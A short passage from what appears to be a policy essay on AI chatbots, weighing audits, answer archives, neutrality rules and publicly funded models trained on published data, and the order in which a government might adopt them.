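Audits and archives are the most effective measures against both problems because they can reveal a change whether or not anyone intended it, but they cannot reverse it. If an audit found that every chatbot had stopped citing local newspapers, the remedy would have to be better terms for the newspapers or another search index.

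Some remedies also make others riskier. An archive of answers would give a neutrality office more power, since its officials could search years of replies for grounds to punish a company. Public funding is safer when the training data is published, as with Apertus. The order of adoption also matters. If a government adopted neutrality rules first and audits later, it would be judging answers before anyone outside the companies could check its judgements.
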